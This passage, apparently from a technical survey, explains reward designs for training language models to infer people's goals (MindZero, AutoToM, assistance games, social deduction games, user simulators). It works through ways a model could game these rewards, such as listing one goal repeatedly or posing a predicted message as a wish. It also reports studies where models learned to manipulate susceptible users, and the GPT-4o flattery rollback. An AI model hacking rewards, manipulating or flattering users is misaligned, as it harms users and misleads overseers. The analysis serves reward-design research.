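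Many goals can fit the same few steps, so Baker and colleagues say the observer needs strong prior assumptions about what kinds of goals people have. An observer whose prior lets goals change can explain the woman's turn as a change of mind, while one whose prior includes subgoals can explain it as a completed errand. The researchers compared several such priors with the judgements of people who watched animated agents in mazes, and found that people made approximately the inferences a rational observer would.

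Their agents always see the whole maze, so the agents' beliefs are true by assumption and only the goal is unknown. To infer a false belief like Sally's, an observer also needs a model of what the agent could see and how that shaped its beliefs.

### Turning the inference into a reward

The maze example has only two goals to compare. In a flat, a person might be collecting any combination of plates, glasses and food, and an assistant has no time to test every combination before each move. In *MindZero*, the expensive calculation takes place only during training. The model reads what the person has done so far and writes a short list of possible goals, giving each a probability *q*. These probabilities add up to 1. The reward for the list is

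$$R = \sum_i q_i \ln\big[P(a \mid m_i)\,P(m_i)\big] \;-\; \sum_i q_i \ln q_i$$

Here *a* is what the person did and m_i is the i-th goal on the list. The first sum is higher when the goals make the actions likely and were plausible before the person acted. The second part, including its minus sign, is the entropy of *q*, which measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities. It is 0 when one goal has all the probability and 0.69 when two goals have half each.

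A separate judge supplies the action likelihoods. It can be a planner, which computes how someone with a given goal would act, or a language model, which Zhang and colleagues do not update during training. GRPO then compares the rewards of 32 lists for the same scene and makes those with higher rewards more probable.

Suppose someone takes a plate out of a cabinet, and the model lists two possible goals, setting the table and loading the dishwasher. The judge gives the action a likelihood of 0.2 if the person is setting the table and 0.05 if they are loading the dishwasher. Each goal has a prior of 0.3, so multiplying likelihood by prior gives 0.06 for setting the table and 0.015 for loading the dishwasher.

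| Probability of table / dishwasher | First sum | Entropy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | −2.81 | 0 | −2.81 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | −3.09 | 0.50 | −2.59 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | −3.51 | 0.69 | −2.81 |

The best choice is 0.8 and 0.2, which is also the answer that Bayes' rule gives for these two goals, since 0.06 is 80% of 0.075. To see that this always holds, write w_i for the product of likelihood and prior, W for the sum of these products over the list, and p_i = w_i / W for the probability that Bayes' rule assigns to each listed goal. The reward then becomes

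$$R = \ln W \;-\; \sum_i q_i \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The sum on the right is never negative, and it is 0 only when every q_i equals p_i. A model can therefore raise its reward by stating the right probabilities or by listing goals with a larger total W. Like a proper scoring rule, the formula favours honest probabilities, but it doesn't require anyone to know which goal the person had.

### A goal that explains everything

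If the reward used only the action likelihood, a model could exploit it by guessing that the person wants every object in the flat, since picking up any object would then serve that goal. Zhang and colleagues call this a form of reward hacking and use the prior to prevent it.

Suppose the judge gives taking the plate a likelihood of 0.9 under this catch-all goal. If the catch-all has the same prior as the other goals, 0.3, a model that lists only the catch-all gets a reward of ln 0.27 = −1.31, which is higher than the −2.59 for the honest list. If its prior is 0.001, the reward falls to ln 0.0009 = −7.01. With that lower prior, the catch-all should get a probability of only about 1% if the model adds it to the honest list as a third goal.

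In the household experiments, a language model supplies these priors by judging whether each goal makes sense. For example, it gives a very low score to putting an apple in the dishwasher. This works as long as the model can distinguish absurd goals from sensible ones.

A carefully calculated likelihood would already count against the catch-all guess. Someone who wants all twenty objects in a room could sensibly fetch any of them next, so the chance of taking the plate is about one in twenty. A planner that divides its probability among the available actions takes this into account. A language model that rates one action at a time can rate each of the twenty as very likely, because its ratings don't have to add up to 1.

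### Listing the same goal twice

Under the formula as printed, the model can also raise its reward by listing the same goal twice, and the prior does not prevent this. Suppose the model lists "setting the table" twice and gives each copy a probability of 0.5. The first sum is −2.81, the same as for a single copy, but the formula treats the copies as different goals and adds an entropy of 0.69. The total reward is −2.12, which is higher than the reward for the honest answer.

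In the rewritten formula, the total W now counts the product 0.06 twice, so the reward is ln 0.12. A list that repeats the best goal N times always earns at least as much as a list of N different goals, because N times the largest product can't be less than the sum of N products. In the household task, where the list has ten entries, ten copies of the table goal would earn ln 0.6 = −0.51.

This follows from the mathematics, and Zhang and colleagues do not report that any model did it. Their household prompt asks for goals that differ in the type and number of objects, but the formula gives no reward for doing so. The paper and its appendices do not describe a step that removes duplicates, although the released code may contain one.

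A designer could fix the problem by merging identical goals and adding their probabilities before computing the reward. The two copies would then count as one goal with probability 1 and earn −2.81, less than the honest list. Merging is easy when a goal is a list of objects and a destination. In the grid experiments, the prompt fixes the order in which the model names the two objects in a goal, so each goal has only one written form. With free text, a program would have to decide whether "she wants tea" and "she would like a hot drink, probably tea" are the same goal, and the model could earn extra reward for any near-copy the program missed.

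### Results in a grid and a flat

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in two simulated settings. The first is a 10-by-10 grid with obstacles and eight coloured objects, where a simulated person wants to put two particular objects next to each other. The second is VirtualHome, the household simulator behind MMToM-QA, where a person might be setting the table or putting food in the fridge. In both, they measured how often the model answered questions correctly and how much faster the person finished the task when a helper acted on the model's guesses. Speedup is the time the person needs alone divided by the time with help, minus 1, so cutting a task from 120 steps to 100 is a speedup of 20%.

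| Task | Model | Before training | After training | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, questions | Qwen3-VL-4B | 37.7% | 95.0% | 68.0% |
| Grid, questions | Qwen3-VL-8B | 43.3% | 92.3% | 68.0% |
| Household, questions | Llama-3.2-3B | 34.8% | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| Household, questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 41.3% | 76.2% | 67.2% |
| Household, questions | Qwen3-4B | 42.8% | 72.7% | 67.2% |
| Grid, speedup | Qwen3-VL-4B | 1.4% | 23.0% | 0.0% |
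| Grid, speedup | Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.1% | 24.5% | 0.0% |
| Household, speedup | Llama-3.2-3B | 2.3% | 4.3% | 17.7% |
| Household, speedup | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.7% | 17.4% | 17.7% |
| Household, speedup | Qwen3-4B | 2.3% | 19.1% | 17.7% |

The trained models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. They learned household assistance from only 20 simulated episodes, which together contain 968 moments when the model had to guess.

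The gains on the questions are large, but the low starting scores make them look larger. Zhang and colleagues report a 1.7- to 2.5-fold increase in accuracy. Every question has two options, so guessing would get 50% right, and all the small models started below that. Part of what they learned may therefore have been how to answer this kind of question at all. After training, the grid models still scored more than 40 percentage points above guessing, and the household models scored 23 to 28 points above it.

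On the grid, the large models' helpers failed because the models' guesses changed so often that the helpers kept turning round and never picked up an object before the task ended. However, the trained models had an advantage over the untrained ones, because only their prompt included the fact that the simulated person always fetches the nearer of the two objects first.

The main text says the household assistance task used different apartments for training and testing, but the appendix lists apartment 3 in both sets. The test covered 16 episodes with three runs each, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better.

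The most encouraging household result is that the trained Qwen3-4B proposed more useful goals than the larger model used to judge it. That judge, Qwen3-235B-A22B, has about 60 times as many parameters and supplied the likelihoods and priors during training. The helper achieved a speedup of 19.1% when Qwen3-4B proposed the goals, but only 12.3% when Qwen3-235B-A22B did. Recognizing a good explanation of someone's behaviour seems easier than coming up with one, which would make this kind of reward useful even when no better model is available to copy.

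Llama-3.2-3B was the exception, as reward training raised its speedup by only two points. It could not write lists of goals in the required format, so Zhang and colleagues had first fine-tuned it on lists written by the untrained Llama-3.1-8B. They suspect that it learned to copy the lists' poor quality as well as their format. It scored best of the three models on household questions, where it only had to choose between two options, so its size alone does not explain the small gain.

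### Removing parts of the reward

To find out which parts of the method matter, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for household assistance with one part missing at a time:

| Version | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Full method | 19.1% |
| Without the prior | 17.0% |
| With a single goal instead of a list | 10.3% |
| Without the entropy term | 5.2% |

Removing the entropy term hurt performance the most, and the table-setting example shows why. Without that term, only the first sum counts, so assigning all the probability to table-setting earns −2.81, while the honest split of 0.8 and 0.2 earns −3.09. The model therefore loses reward for expressing uncertainty, even when it has seen only one action and that action fits several goals. A helper that commits to the wrong goal early has to undo its work later.

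The model without the entropy term did only half as well as the single-goal version, even though it should also settle on a single goal and so perform about as well. The other entries on its list may have become useless or misleading. The gap could also be partly chance, since the paper gives no error margins for these figures.

The entropy term also lets the model raise its reward by duplicating a goal. Without that term, two copies of a goal get the same reward as one. The ablation still suggests that the trained model was not simply repeating itself, because ten copies of one goal give a helper no more information than a single guess, and the full method did much better than a helper with a single guess.

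The prior contributed only 2.1 points, which is surprising if nothing else stops the model from naming every object in the flat. The output format may already have prevented some of this. It allows five types of task and a fixed set of objects and destinations, and the prompt tells the model that the person is doing only one of these tasks. A prior would probably matter more if the model could propose any goal.

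### Twelve people in a simulated flat

The results above come from simulated people, so Zhang and colleagues also recruited 12 students at Johns Hopkins University. The students did four household tasks in a simulated apartment on a computer, with or without a helper. The speedup was 2.6% when the helper used the untrained Qwen3-4B, 19.7% with the trained version and 23.4% with Gemini-3-Flash. The trained version beat the untrained one on all four tasks, by 6 to 26 points.

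Zhang and colleagues report no statistically significant difference between the trained model and Gemini-3-Flash (p = 0.24) and call the two comparable, but the study is too small to establish that. The published averages for each task reproduce the standard errors of 6.3 and 6.4 points if the data points are the four tasks, not the 12 people. They also reproduce the p-value if the test is one-sided, while the more usual two-sided test gives about 0.49. A test with four data points could easily miss even a sizeable difference.

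The experiment shows that the method can help people whose movements did not come from a planner. But the researchers assigned the students tasks of the same types as the training tasks. The model had to work out which task a student was doing, so the study did not test whether it could infer a wish the student had formed on their own.

### Doing the inference at answer time

A model can also do inverse planning each time it gets a question, without any training, as in the restaurant experiment by Gelpí and colleagues. Telling GPT-4o to reason step by step worked much worse than combining its likelihoods with Bayes' rule. When the Japanese restaurant was closed, step-by-step reasoning gave a probability of only 11.9% to the explanation that best fits the agent's path. Two other methods, which have a model reason and reflect repeatedly, gave increasing probability to the agent preferring Chinese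 food, because that is what it ended up eating. They did not account for the agent first walking towards the Japanese restaurant.

Gelpí and colleagues had to set up the problem by hand for this experiment. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automated that step. A language model picks out what happened in a story and which mental states seem relevant, suggests a few possible values for each state, and estimates the probabilities that connect them. AutoToM discards unlikely values and applies Bayes' rule to the rest. If the answer is too uncertain, it adds another mental state or an earlier event and tries again.

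In one of AutoToM's examples, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey then nibbles them without her noticing, and she starts arranging them for a customer. AutoToM has to infer whether she believes the roses are fresh. It first models only the state of the roses, what Kavya observes and what she believes, which gives a probability of 50%. It scores this attempt by its certainty minus a small penalty for complexity, which gives −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733. This is below the threshold of −0.693, so it adds her goal and her action. These show that she believes the roses are fresh, because a florist who wants a beautiful bouquet would hardly use roses she believed were damaged.

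With GPT-4o as its language model, AutoToM averaged 80.9% on five sets of theory-of-mind questions, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone. On MMToM-QA, it raised accuracy from 44.0% to 75.5%. However, it has to call the language model repeatedly for every question. Without the step that discards unlikely values early, AutoToM used 53% more tokens and was about as accurate.

*MindZero* compares its trained models with AutoToM and with ThoughtTracing, another method from 2025, which keeps several guesses about a person's thoughts and updates them as events unfold. These are the results on the household questions, with the computation in trillions of operations:

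| Method | Accuracy | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B alone | 42.8% | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-4B with ThoughtTracing | 54.5% | 291.2 |
| Qwen3-4B with AutoToM | 54.7% | 177.5 |
| Qwen3-4B trained with MindZero | 72.7% | 13.1 |
| Gemini-3-Flash with AutoToM | 80.2% | Not public |

For a small model, training is clearly the better choice here. The trained model scored 18 points higher than AutoToM with less than a tenth of the computation. Some of this advantage comes from training on episodes from the same dataset, which the other methods did not do. Small models also made formatting errors that AutoToM could not parse, and Zhang and colleagues counted each of these as an even split between the options.

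AutoToM with Gemini-3-Flash scored higher than any of the trained models. A developer can improve AutoToM by switching to a better language model, whereas a trained model has to be retrained to benefit from a better judge. AutoToM also covers nested beliefs, such as what Anne thinks Sally thinks, which *MindZero* leaves for future work. A developer can inspect AutoToM's intermediate probabilities to see whether a wrong answer came from misreading the story or misjudging what people do. An assistant that has to react while someone is walking across the kitchen probably can't wait for all those language model calls, and Zhang and colleagues left both methods out of the assistance tests because they were too slow.

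### The psychology built into the judge

Rewarding a model for explaining behaviour removes the need for labels. But behaviour alone cannot determine what someone wants, so the judge has to assume how people's goals lead to their actions.

The confidence of the answer also depends on the planner used as the judge. In the maze example, one step east gave the red object a probability of 80% because the agent's rationality level was set to 1. With a level of 2, the same step gives 94%, and with a level of 0.2, only 57%. All three figures follow correctly from Bayes' rule. A model trained with a planner learns to be as confident as that planner's setting implies, whether or not real people act that consistently.

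The trained model learns the judge's errors. Suppose that people who are loading a dishwasher take plates out of cabinets much more often than the judge predicts, perhaps because they put dirty plates back by mistake. The true likelihood is 0.2 for both goals, so the correct probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5. The judge still uses a likelihood of 0.05 for the dishwasher goal, so the correct answer gets a reward of −2.81, while the wrong answer of 0.8 and 0.2 gets a higher reward of −2.59. More training data will not correct this, because the judge makes the same mistake in every episode.

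On the grid, the simulated person follows the shortest path to the nearer object and carries it to the other one, with some random steps during testing. A planner that makes the same assumptions would interpret this person's actions almost perfectly. The high scores show that a model can learn to interpret someone who plans this way, but they are little evidence of how well it would interpret someone who takes a detour to avoid waking a baby.

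A language model learns a broader and less explicit psychology from human writing, and it might well interpret the detour correctly. But its mistakes are harder to predict. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AutoToM's language model can estimate likelihoods inaccurately when several possible mental states are similar. *MindZero* uses similar prompts to compute its household rewards, so it may well have the same weakness. Similar goals are common in a household, where one person may need two plates and another three.

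Such errors also do more harm in training than at answer time. AutoToM's mistake affects one answer, but under GRPO, a model that proposes a goal the judge overrates gets too much reward and becomes more likely to propose that goal again. A prior can catch an obvious case like the catch-all goal, but a goal that is only slightly too broad, such as a full table setting when the person wants only a glass, would be harder to notice.

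A designer can check the judge before training by comparing its likelihoods with what people with known goals actually do. The sessions with the 12 students could be used for this, since the researchers knew each student's task. The check requires some cases with known answers, but far fewer than labelling the whole training set would, and it tests the likelihoods that the rest of the reward depends on.

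### Predicting a user's next message

For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent of an action is the user's next message. A designer could have the model write down what it thinks the user wants, then measure how much this guess helps another language model predict what the user writes next:

$$R = \ln P(\text{message} \mid \text{conversation, guess}) - \ln P(\text{message} \mid \text{conversation})$$

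If the guess raises the probability of the message from 0.02 to 0.06, it earns ln 3 ≈ 1.10. A guess that leaves the probability unchanged earns 0, and one that lowers it earns a negative reward. The private notes in *ThoughtTrace* helped language models predict users' next messages, which is some reason to expect this signal to work.

An advantage of this design over the formula in *MindZero* is that the model has to commit to its guess before the message arrives, so it can't copy the message. In *MindZero*, the model sees the actions that its guesses must explain, so it could propose a goal that merely restates them. For example, "she wants to walk to the cupboard" makes the walk almost certain but explains nothing. The household format rules out such goals, but a model guessing in free text could still propose them.

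The model making the guess can still predict the user's next message and present the prediction as a desire. For example, "The user wants to ask for a more structured breakdown" would help the predictor a great deal if the user asks for that next. That guess would earn more reward than the true explanation, that the user is disappointed because the checklist ignored the conference. To discourage this, the designer could score the guess on several later messages instead of one, since disappointment should keep affecting the conversation after the first request.

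A reward based on the user's next message would give a model little credit for inferring thoughts that don't affect that message. Much of the dissatisfaction in the *ThoughtTrace* notes never showed in the messages. A user who finds an answer useless may say thank you and leave, just as a satisfied user would, so this reward would not train a model to tell the two apart.

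## Rewarding success in dealing with another agent

A designer can also reward the result of an interaction without scoring the model's inference. For example, an assistant earns a point if it brings the woman at the cupboard the drink she wanted, whatever it wrote about her beforehand. The designer hopes the model will learn to infer beliefs and wishes because doing so leads to better results. *MindZero* also tested its models as helpers, but it trained them on how well their guesses explained behaviour.

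Rewarding success is attractive because the reward depends only on what the model does, whereas a model can earn a question-answering reward for correct statements about a person that it would never use.

### Predicting a player and beating one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, give names to the two abilities involved. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict another agent's behaviour. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt to that agent by responding rationally to what it does. They measure the two like this:

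$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{literal}} = D\big(\phi(a_1,\dots,a_T),\, \phi(\hat a_1,\dots,\hat a_T)\big) \qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{functional}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t^{*} - r_t)$$

In the first formula, the a's are the other agent's actions over T rounds, and the hats mark the model's predictions. The function φ can translate actions into something more abstract, such as goals or beliefs, and D measures how far apart the predicted and actual values are. In the second formula, r* is the reward that the best possible response to this particular partner would have earned, r is what the model earned, and the difference between them is called regret.

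Their simplest test is Rock, Paper, Scissors, played for 100 rounds against an opponent that makes the same move every time. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The last column shows the regret of a player that always chose the move that beats the one the model predicted.

| Player | Opponent's moves predicted | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
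| Simple table-based learner | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

Llama-2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, predicted nearly every move but still played hardly better than chance. A player who picks among the three moves at random wins, ties and loses equally often, which gives a regret of 1. When Riemer and colleagues gave the newer Llama-3 70B the opponent's next move in advance, it still had a regret of 0.238, almost three times that of the table-based learner, which was not given the move.

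The last row shows the opposite pattern for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model from 2025, which played almost perfectly but named the opponent's next move correctly less than two thirds of the time. It did not play as well in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent whose moves depended on the model's own. There it predicted 88.9% of the opponent's moves correctly but scored 4.79 points per round less than the best response would have.

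A model can predict someone who always plays rock by continuing the pattern, without any insight into their mind. The experiments also used prompting, and Riemer and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning would easily fix the models' play in games this small. The results still matter for reward design, because a model rewarded for correct predictions may not act on them. Rewarding a model for winning may also leave it unable to say what its opponent will do.

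### Helping someone whose goal is hidden

The standard way to reward cooperation is an assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which represents what the human wants and is known only to her. If she wants coffee, the robot should want her to have coffee, rather than want coffee for itself.

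Because both players gain when the robot understands her, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, although nothing in the reward mentions teaching or learning. One of their examples involves office supplies. The human makes two items, and the robot, having watched her, makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. The robot starts with no idea of θ and expects her to make whatever she likes best at that moment. Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she very slightly prefers staples:

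| She makes | Value to her | Robot's estimate of θ | Robot makes | Value to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 0.5 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

She gives up 0.02 now to show the robot that she hardly minds which she gets, and ends up about 4 points better off. The same calculation applies whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). An observer who assumes that people always act on their immediate preferences would misread her, so the robot also has to consider that she may be acting to inform it. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen human preferences, robots did better after watching demonstrations designed to teach than after watching efficient ones.

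*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a game much larger than these tiny ones, in an environment based on Minecraft. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see, so the assistant has to work out which of more than 10^400 possible houses it is from what the person has built so far. Each correct block that either of them places or removes earns 1 point, and each mistake loses 1.

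Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with PPO, using only this reward. It learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong and lost it points, and the points it received depended partly on what the person was doing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks made it slightly more active, but they warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant would gain by stopping the person from building.

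Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from choosing an action. One part of a neural network predicts which block belongs in each position, another predicts what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses both to compare possible actions. The results below come from tests with a simulated person on houses that the assistants had not seen in training:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
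|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, shared reward only | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best modified version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They were particularly impressed by how it handled corrections. When someone removed one block from a wall that was too high, the assistant removed others that were wrong for the same reason.

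The comparison with PPO suggests that inference may not develop just because it would be useful. AssistanceZero's network was given the true blueprint during training and learned to predict it with a logarithmic score, much as a question-answering model learns from labels. AssistanceZero also added a search procedure at the same time, which may account for some of the improvement. The blueprint was available because the researchers had chosen it, but computing the reward for helping a real person would require knowing what that person wanted to build.

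### Finding the impostor

In games with hidden roles, each player's true role is known because the program assigns it. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified version of *Among Us*. Crewmates move between rooms and complete tasks while one impostor tries to kill them. When someone finds a body, the players discuss what they saw and vote to eject a suspect. The crewmates receive 1 point for winning and −1 for losing.

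That reward comes once per game, after thousands of words, so it does little to show which remark helped. Sarkar and colleagues therefore added two signals. To train listening, the program asks every crewmate after each message whom they would vote for, and training raises the probability they give to the true impostor. To train speaking, the program rewards each message according to how it changes the other crewmates' beliefs about who the impostor is. Suppose a player says "I saw Green leave the room with the body", and three crewmates each raise their probability for the real impostor from 0.2 to 0.5. In a simple version of the reward, the player would immediately receive 3 × 0.3 = 0.9.

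Crewmates trained this way won twice as often as those trained with standard reinforcement learning. They also won over three times as often as untrained models more than four times their size. They learned to accuse suspects directly and cite evidence, and their strategies also worked against impostors that adapted to them.

A larger comparison from October 2026 supports the view that rewarding only wins is a poor way to train a model. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained a model to play one seat in each of six games, with a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 otherwise. In Avalon, where a few evil players hide in a group and sabotage its missions, the average reward rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. In Werewolf, it rose as high as 0.88, then fell to 0.38. The best result was about 0.63 in Secret Hitler,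 where votes and policies leave a clearer record of who is on which side.

They then dropped the game and rewarded models directly for naming the hidden roles after reading part of a transcript. Accuracy rose for every model in the table, which gives the figures for early and late in training:

| Model | Avalon: each player's team | Werewolf: who the wolves are |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55% → 78% | 46% → 65% |
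| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% → 71% | 47% → 65% |
| Qwen3-4B | 62% → 70% | 33% → 44% |
| GLM-4-9B | 58% → 69% | 29% → 50% |

The baseline for the Avalon scores is 60%, because three of the players in a standard five-player game are good and calling everybody good would be right that often. A more convincing sign of learning is that the models improved most when they had more evidence. In Werewolf, Qwen2.5-7B's score for identifying the wolves, which penalizes both missed wolves and false accusations, rose from 0.42 to 0.53 after one day of discussion, but from 0.34 to 0.75 after three. The results are preliminary, and the paper describes one Avalon curve, for another model, as a placeholder until a stable run finishes.

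Zhang and colleagues report that combining rewards for reading other players with rewards for influencing them also improved play in full games. So the reward that worked best was again one that could be checked against a known answer. A role is also easier to define than a mental state. A crewmate who knows that Green is the impostor knows roughly what Green wants, but not whom Green suspects of having seen the murder.

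### A bonus for predicting beliefs

Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed paying for that kind of knowledge as well. They trained small neural networks, not language models, and built each one so that researchers could read its beliefs about the game from inside it. An agent then predicts what the others believe and earns a bonus for being close. In simplified form, the reward is

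$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda \cdot \lVert \hat b - b \rVert$$

Here b is the other agent's actual belief, b̂ is the prediction, and λ sets how much the bonus counts. The experiments were preliminary and used one small game that mixed cooperation with competition.

This is one of the few designs in which the reward depends on how well a guess matches a belief the other agent actually holds. This is possible because the other agent is a program whose internal state researchers can inspect, which they can't do with people. However, the beliefs of someone who has learned nothing are the easiest to predict, so an agent could raise its bonus by keeping others out of the rooms where things happen. A designer can prevent this by having the agent predict beliefs in recorded games, where it can't influence what anyone sees.

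### Conversation and persuasion

Conversations rarely come with a score, so researchers usually have a language model rate them. In *Sotopia-RL* (2025), two models play characters with private goals, such as a buyer and a seller who each have a price in mind. A judge model rates how well a character did, and the method divides that rating among the character's individual remarks. It also counts the effect on the relationship and what the character learned, so a seller who gets a high price by insulting the buyer receives a lower reward than one who gets the same price politely.

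For persuasion, the natural reward is how far the listener moves towards the speaker's position. *ToMAP* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with this reward, using another language model as the listener. Before each turn, the persuader considers likely objections, and a separate classifier estimates how far the listener currently agrees with each. The system persuaded its listeners better than GPT-4o did. The classifier does part of the inference, so the persuader mainly has to learn from the reward how to use the classifier's estimates.

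Both methods replace the other person with a model. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) explains that this is common because reinforcement learning can need very many trial conversations, each of which would otherwise take a real person's time.

### A policy that works on everyone

An assistant that always brings both tea and coffee satisfies every visitor without finding out anything about them. If it isn't penalized for bringing the extra cup, rewarding it for satisfying visitors won't teach it to tell tea drinkers from coffee drinkers. Laidlaw and colleagues point out something similar in their game, where digging a foundation takes very little knowledge of the house. Later building work, such as decoration, does depend on the individual plan.

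Competitive games can have the same property. A player who picks rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent, without having to watch what the opponent does. This strategy falls short only when the opponent has a habit the player could exploit.

Riemer and colleagues suggest a way to check, before training, whether a task tests theory of mind. The trainer takes the best response to one partner, uses it on another partner from the same group, and measures the regret. In their Rock, Paper, Scissors test, paper is the best response to someone who always plays rock. It has a regret of 0 against rock, 1 against paper and 2 against scissors, for an average of 1 per round. If the average is close to 0, the partners are so alike, or the task so forgiving, that success is weak evidence of theory of mind.

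The calculation is impractical for open-ended chat because nobody knows the best response to a given user, and this makes good results hard to interpret. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant that people preferred to the original version. Some participants praised it for being personal and aware of context, which suggests it adapted to them. Others liked its clear sections and bold headings, which would please most readers.

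### Learning the habits of a simulated partner

Suh and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the choice of simulated user matters. They trained several copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO, each in conversation with a different simulated user, and kept everything else the same. One simulated user was a 14-billion-parameter model told to act like a person, which is the usual method. Another was the same model after fine-tuning on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. Two language models judged every conversation.

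The table gives the judges' scores out of 100 when each assistant talked to the users in the left-hand column. A third simulator, fine-tuned on later conversations, was not used in training.

| Simulated user in the test | Original assistant | Trained with role-playing user | Trained with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
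| Fine-tuned on later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the role-playing user gained 20 points with that user and about 12 with the other partners. It showed no gain with 283 real people, who compared assistants side by side on writing tasks and preferred it to the original 50.6% of the time. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1% of comparisons with the original and 57.3% of those with the other trained assistant.

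Suh and colleagues attribute this to how the role-player behaves. It is cooperative and writes clear, well-organised messages, while real people are vague, leave things out and get annoyed. An assistant trained only with the role-player therefore gets little practice in working out what real users mean. Giving the role-player random personalities, such as an impatient one, helped somewhat. Using a more capable model as the role-player did not significantly help, but using a larger fine-tuned simulator produced a better assistant.

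They recommend testing assistants on simulators not used in training, as a cheap substitute for a study with people. In the table, this test identifies the better assistant, but it also shows a 12-point gain for the weaker one that real users did not notice. The writing tasks were narrower than the simulated conversations, which may explain part of the gap. Reusing the same judges may explain another part, because testing with a new simulated user does not reveal what an assistant has learned about pleasing the judge.

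Laidlaw and colleagues had the same problem with their simulated builders. One that planned its actions to maximise reward finished 82% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. One trained only to imitate people, using 18 recorded sessions, finished 9% because its small errors accumulated. One that combined imitation with planning finished 26%, and assistants trained with this kind of builder seemed to work best with other partners too.

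Newer simulators are designed to copy what users think as well as what they write. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains models of 4 and 9 billion parameters on the user's side of real conversations, then on the private notes from *ThoughtTrace*. The notes give the simulated user reasons for its messages.

### Changing the wish instead of reading it

An assistant can also change what a person wants during a conversation. Suppose again that 60% of visitors want tea and 40% want coffee. One assistant studies each visitor and guesses correctly 80% of the time. Another tries to talk every visitor into coffee, succeeds with 95% of the tea drinkers, and then serves everyone coffee. Each assistant earns 1 point for each visitor who is satisfied at the end.

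| What the assistant does | Reward from those who wanted tea | Reward from those who wanted coffee | Average reward | Visitors who got what they first wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always serves tea | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 60% |
| Infers the wish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 80% |
| Talks everyone into coffee | 0.95 | 1 | 0.97 | 40% |

Training on this reward favours the third assistant, even though it serves visitors' original wishes worse than one that always brings tea. The third assistant would earn more than the second as long as it persuaded over two thirds of the tea drinkers. Asking each visitor what they wanted would earn a full point if they answered accurately and did not mind the question. The incentive to persuade is therefore strongest where people have only a vague idea of what they want, which is also where inference would be most valuable.

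Hadfield-Menell and colleagues exclude this by defining θ as fixed throughout their game. A reward based on users' approval does not exclude it. Laidlaw and colleagues list it among the weaknesses of training on human feedback, since people can be fooled into approving of unhelpful actions.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the danger of rewarding models for winning users' approval. The models were trained with simulated users, some of whom were susceptible to manipulation, and learned to manipulate those users. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the reward taught the models to infer who they were, and the models behaved normally with everyone else. Further safety training and language-model judges sometimes helped, but sometimes made the manipulation subtler.

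Those were small models with artificial users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then its main chatbot model, because it flattered users excessively. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Flattery is another way to win approval without being more helpful, though it does not necessarily change what anyone wants. In the hidden-role games, Zhang and colleagues deliberately rewarded influence, and their models learned to steer other players' votes and approvals. Learning to influence players was less reliable than learning to read them, and depended more on exactly how the reward was defined.

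### Judging by the original wish

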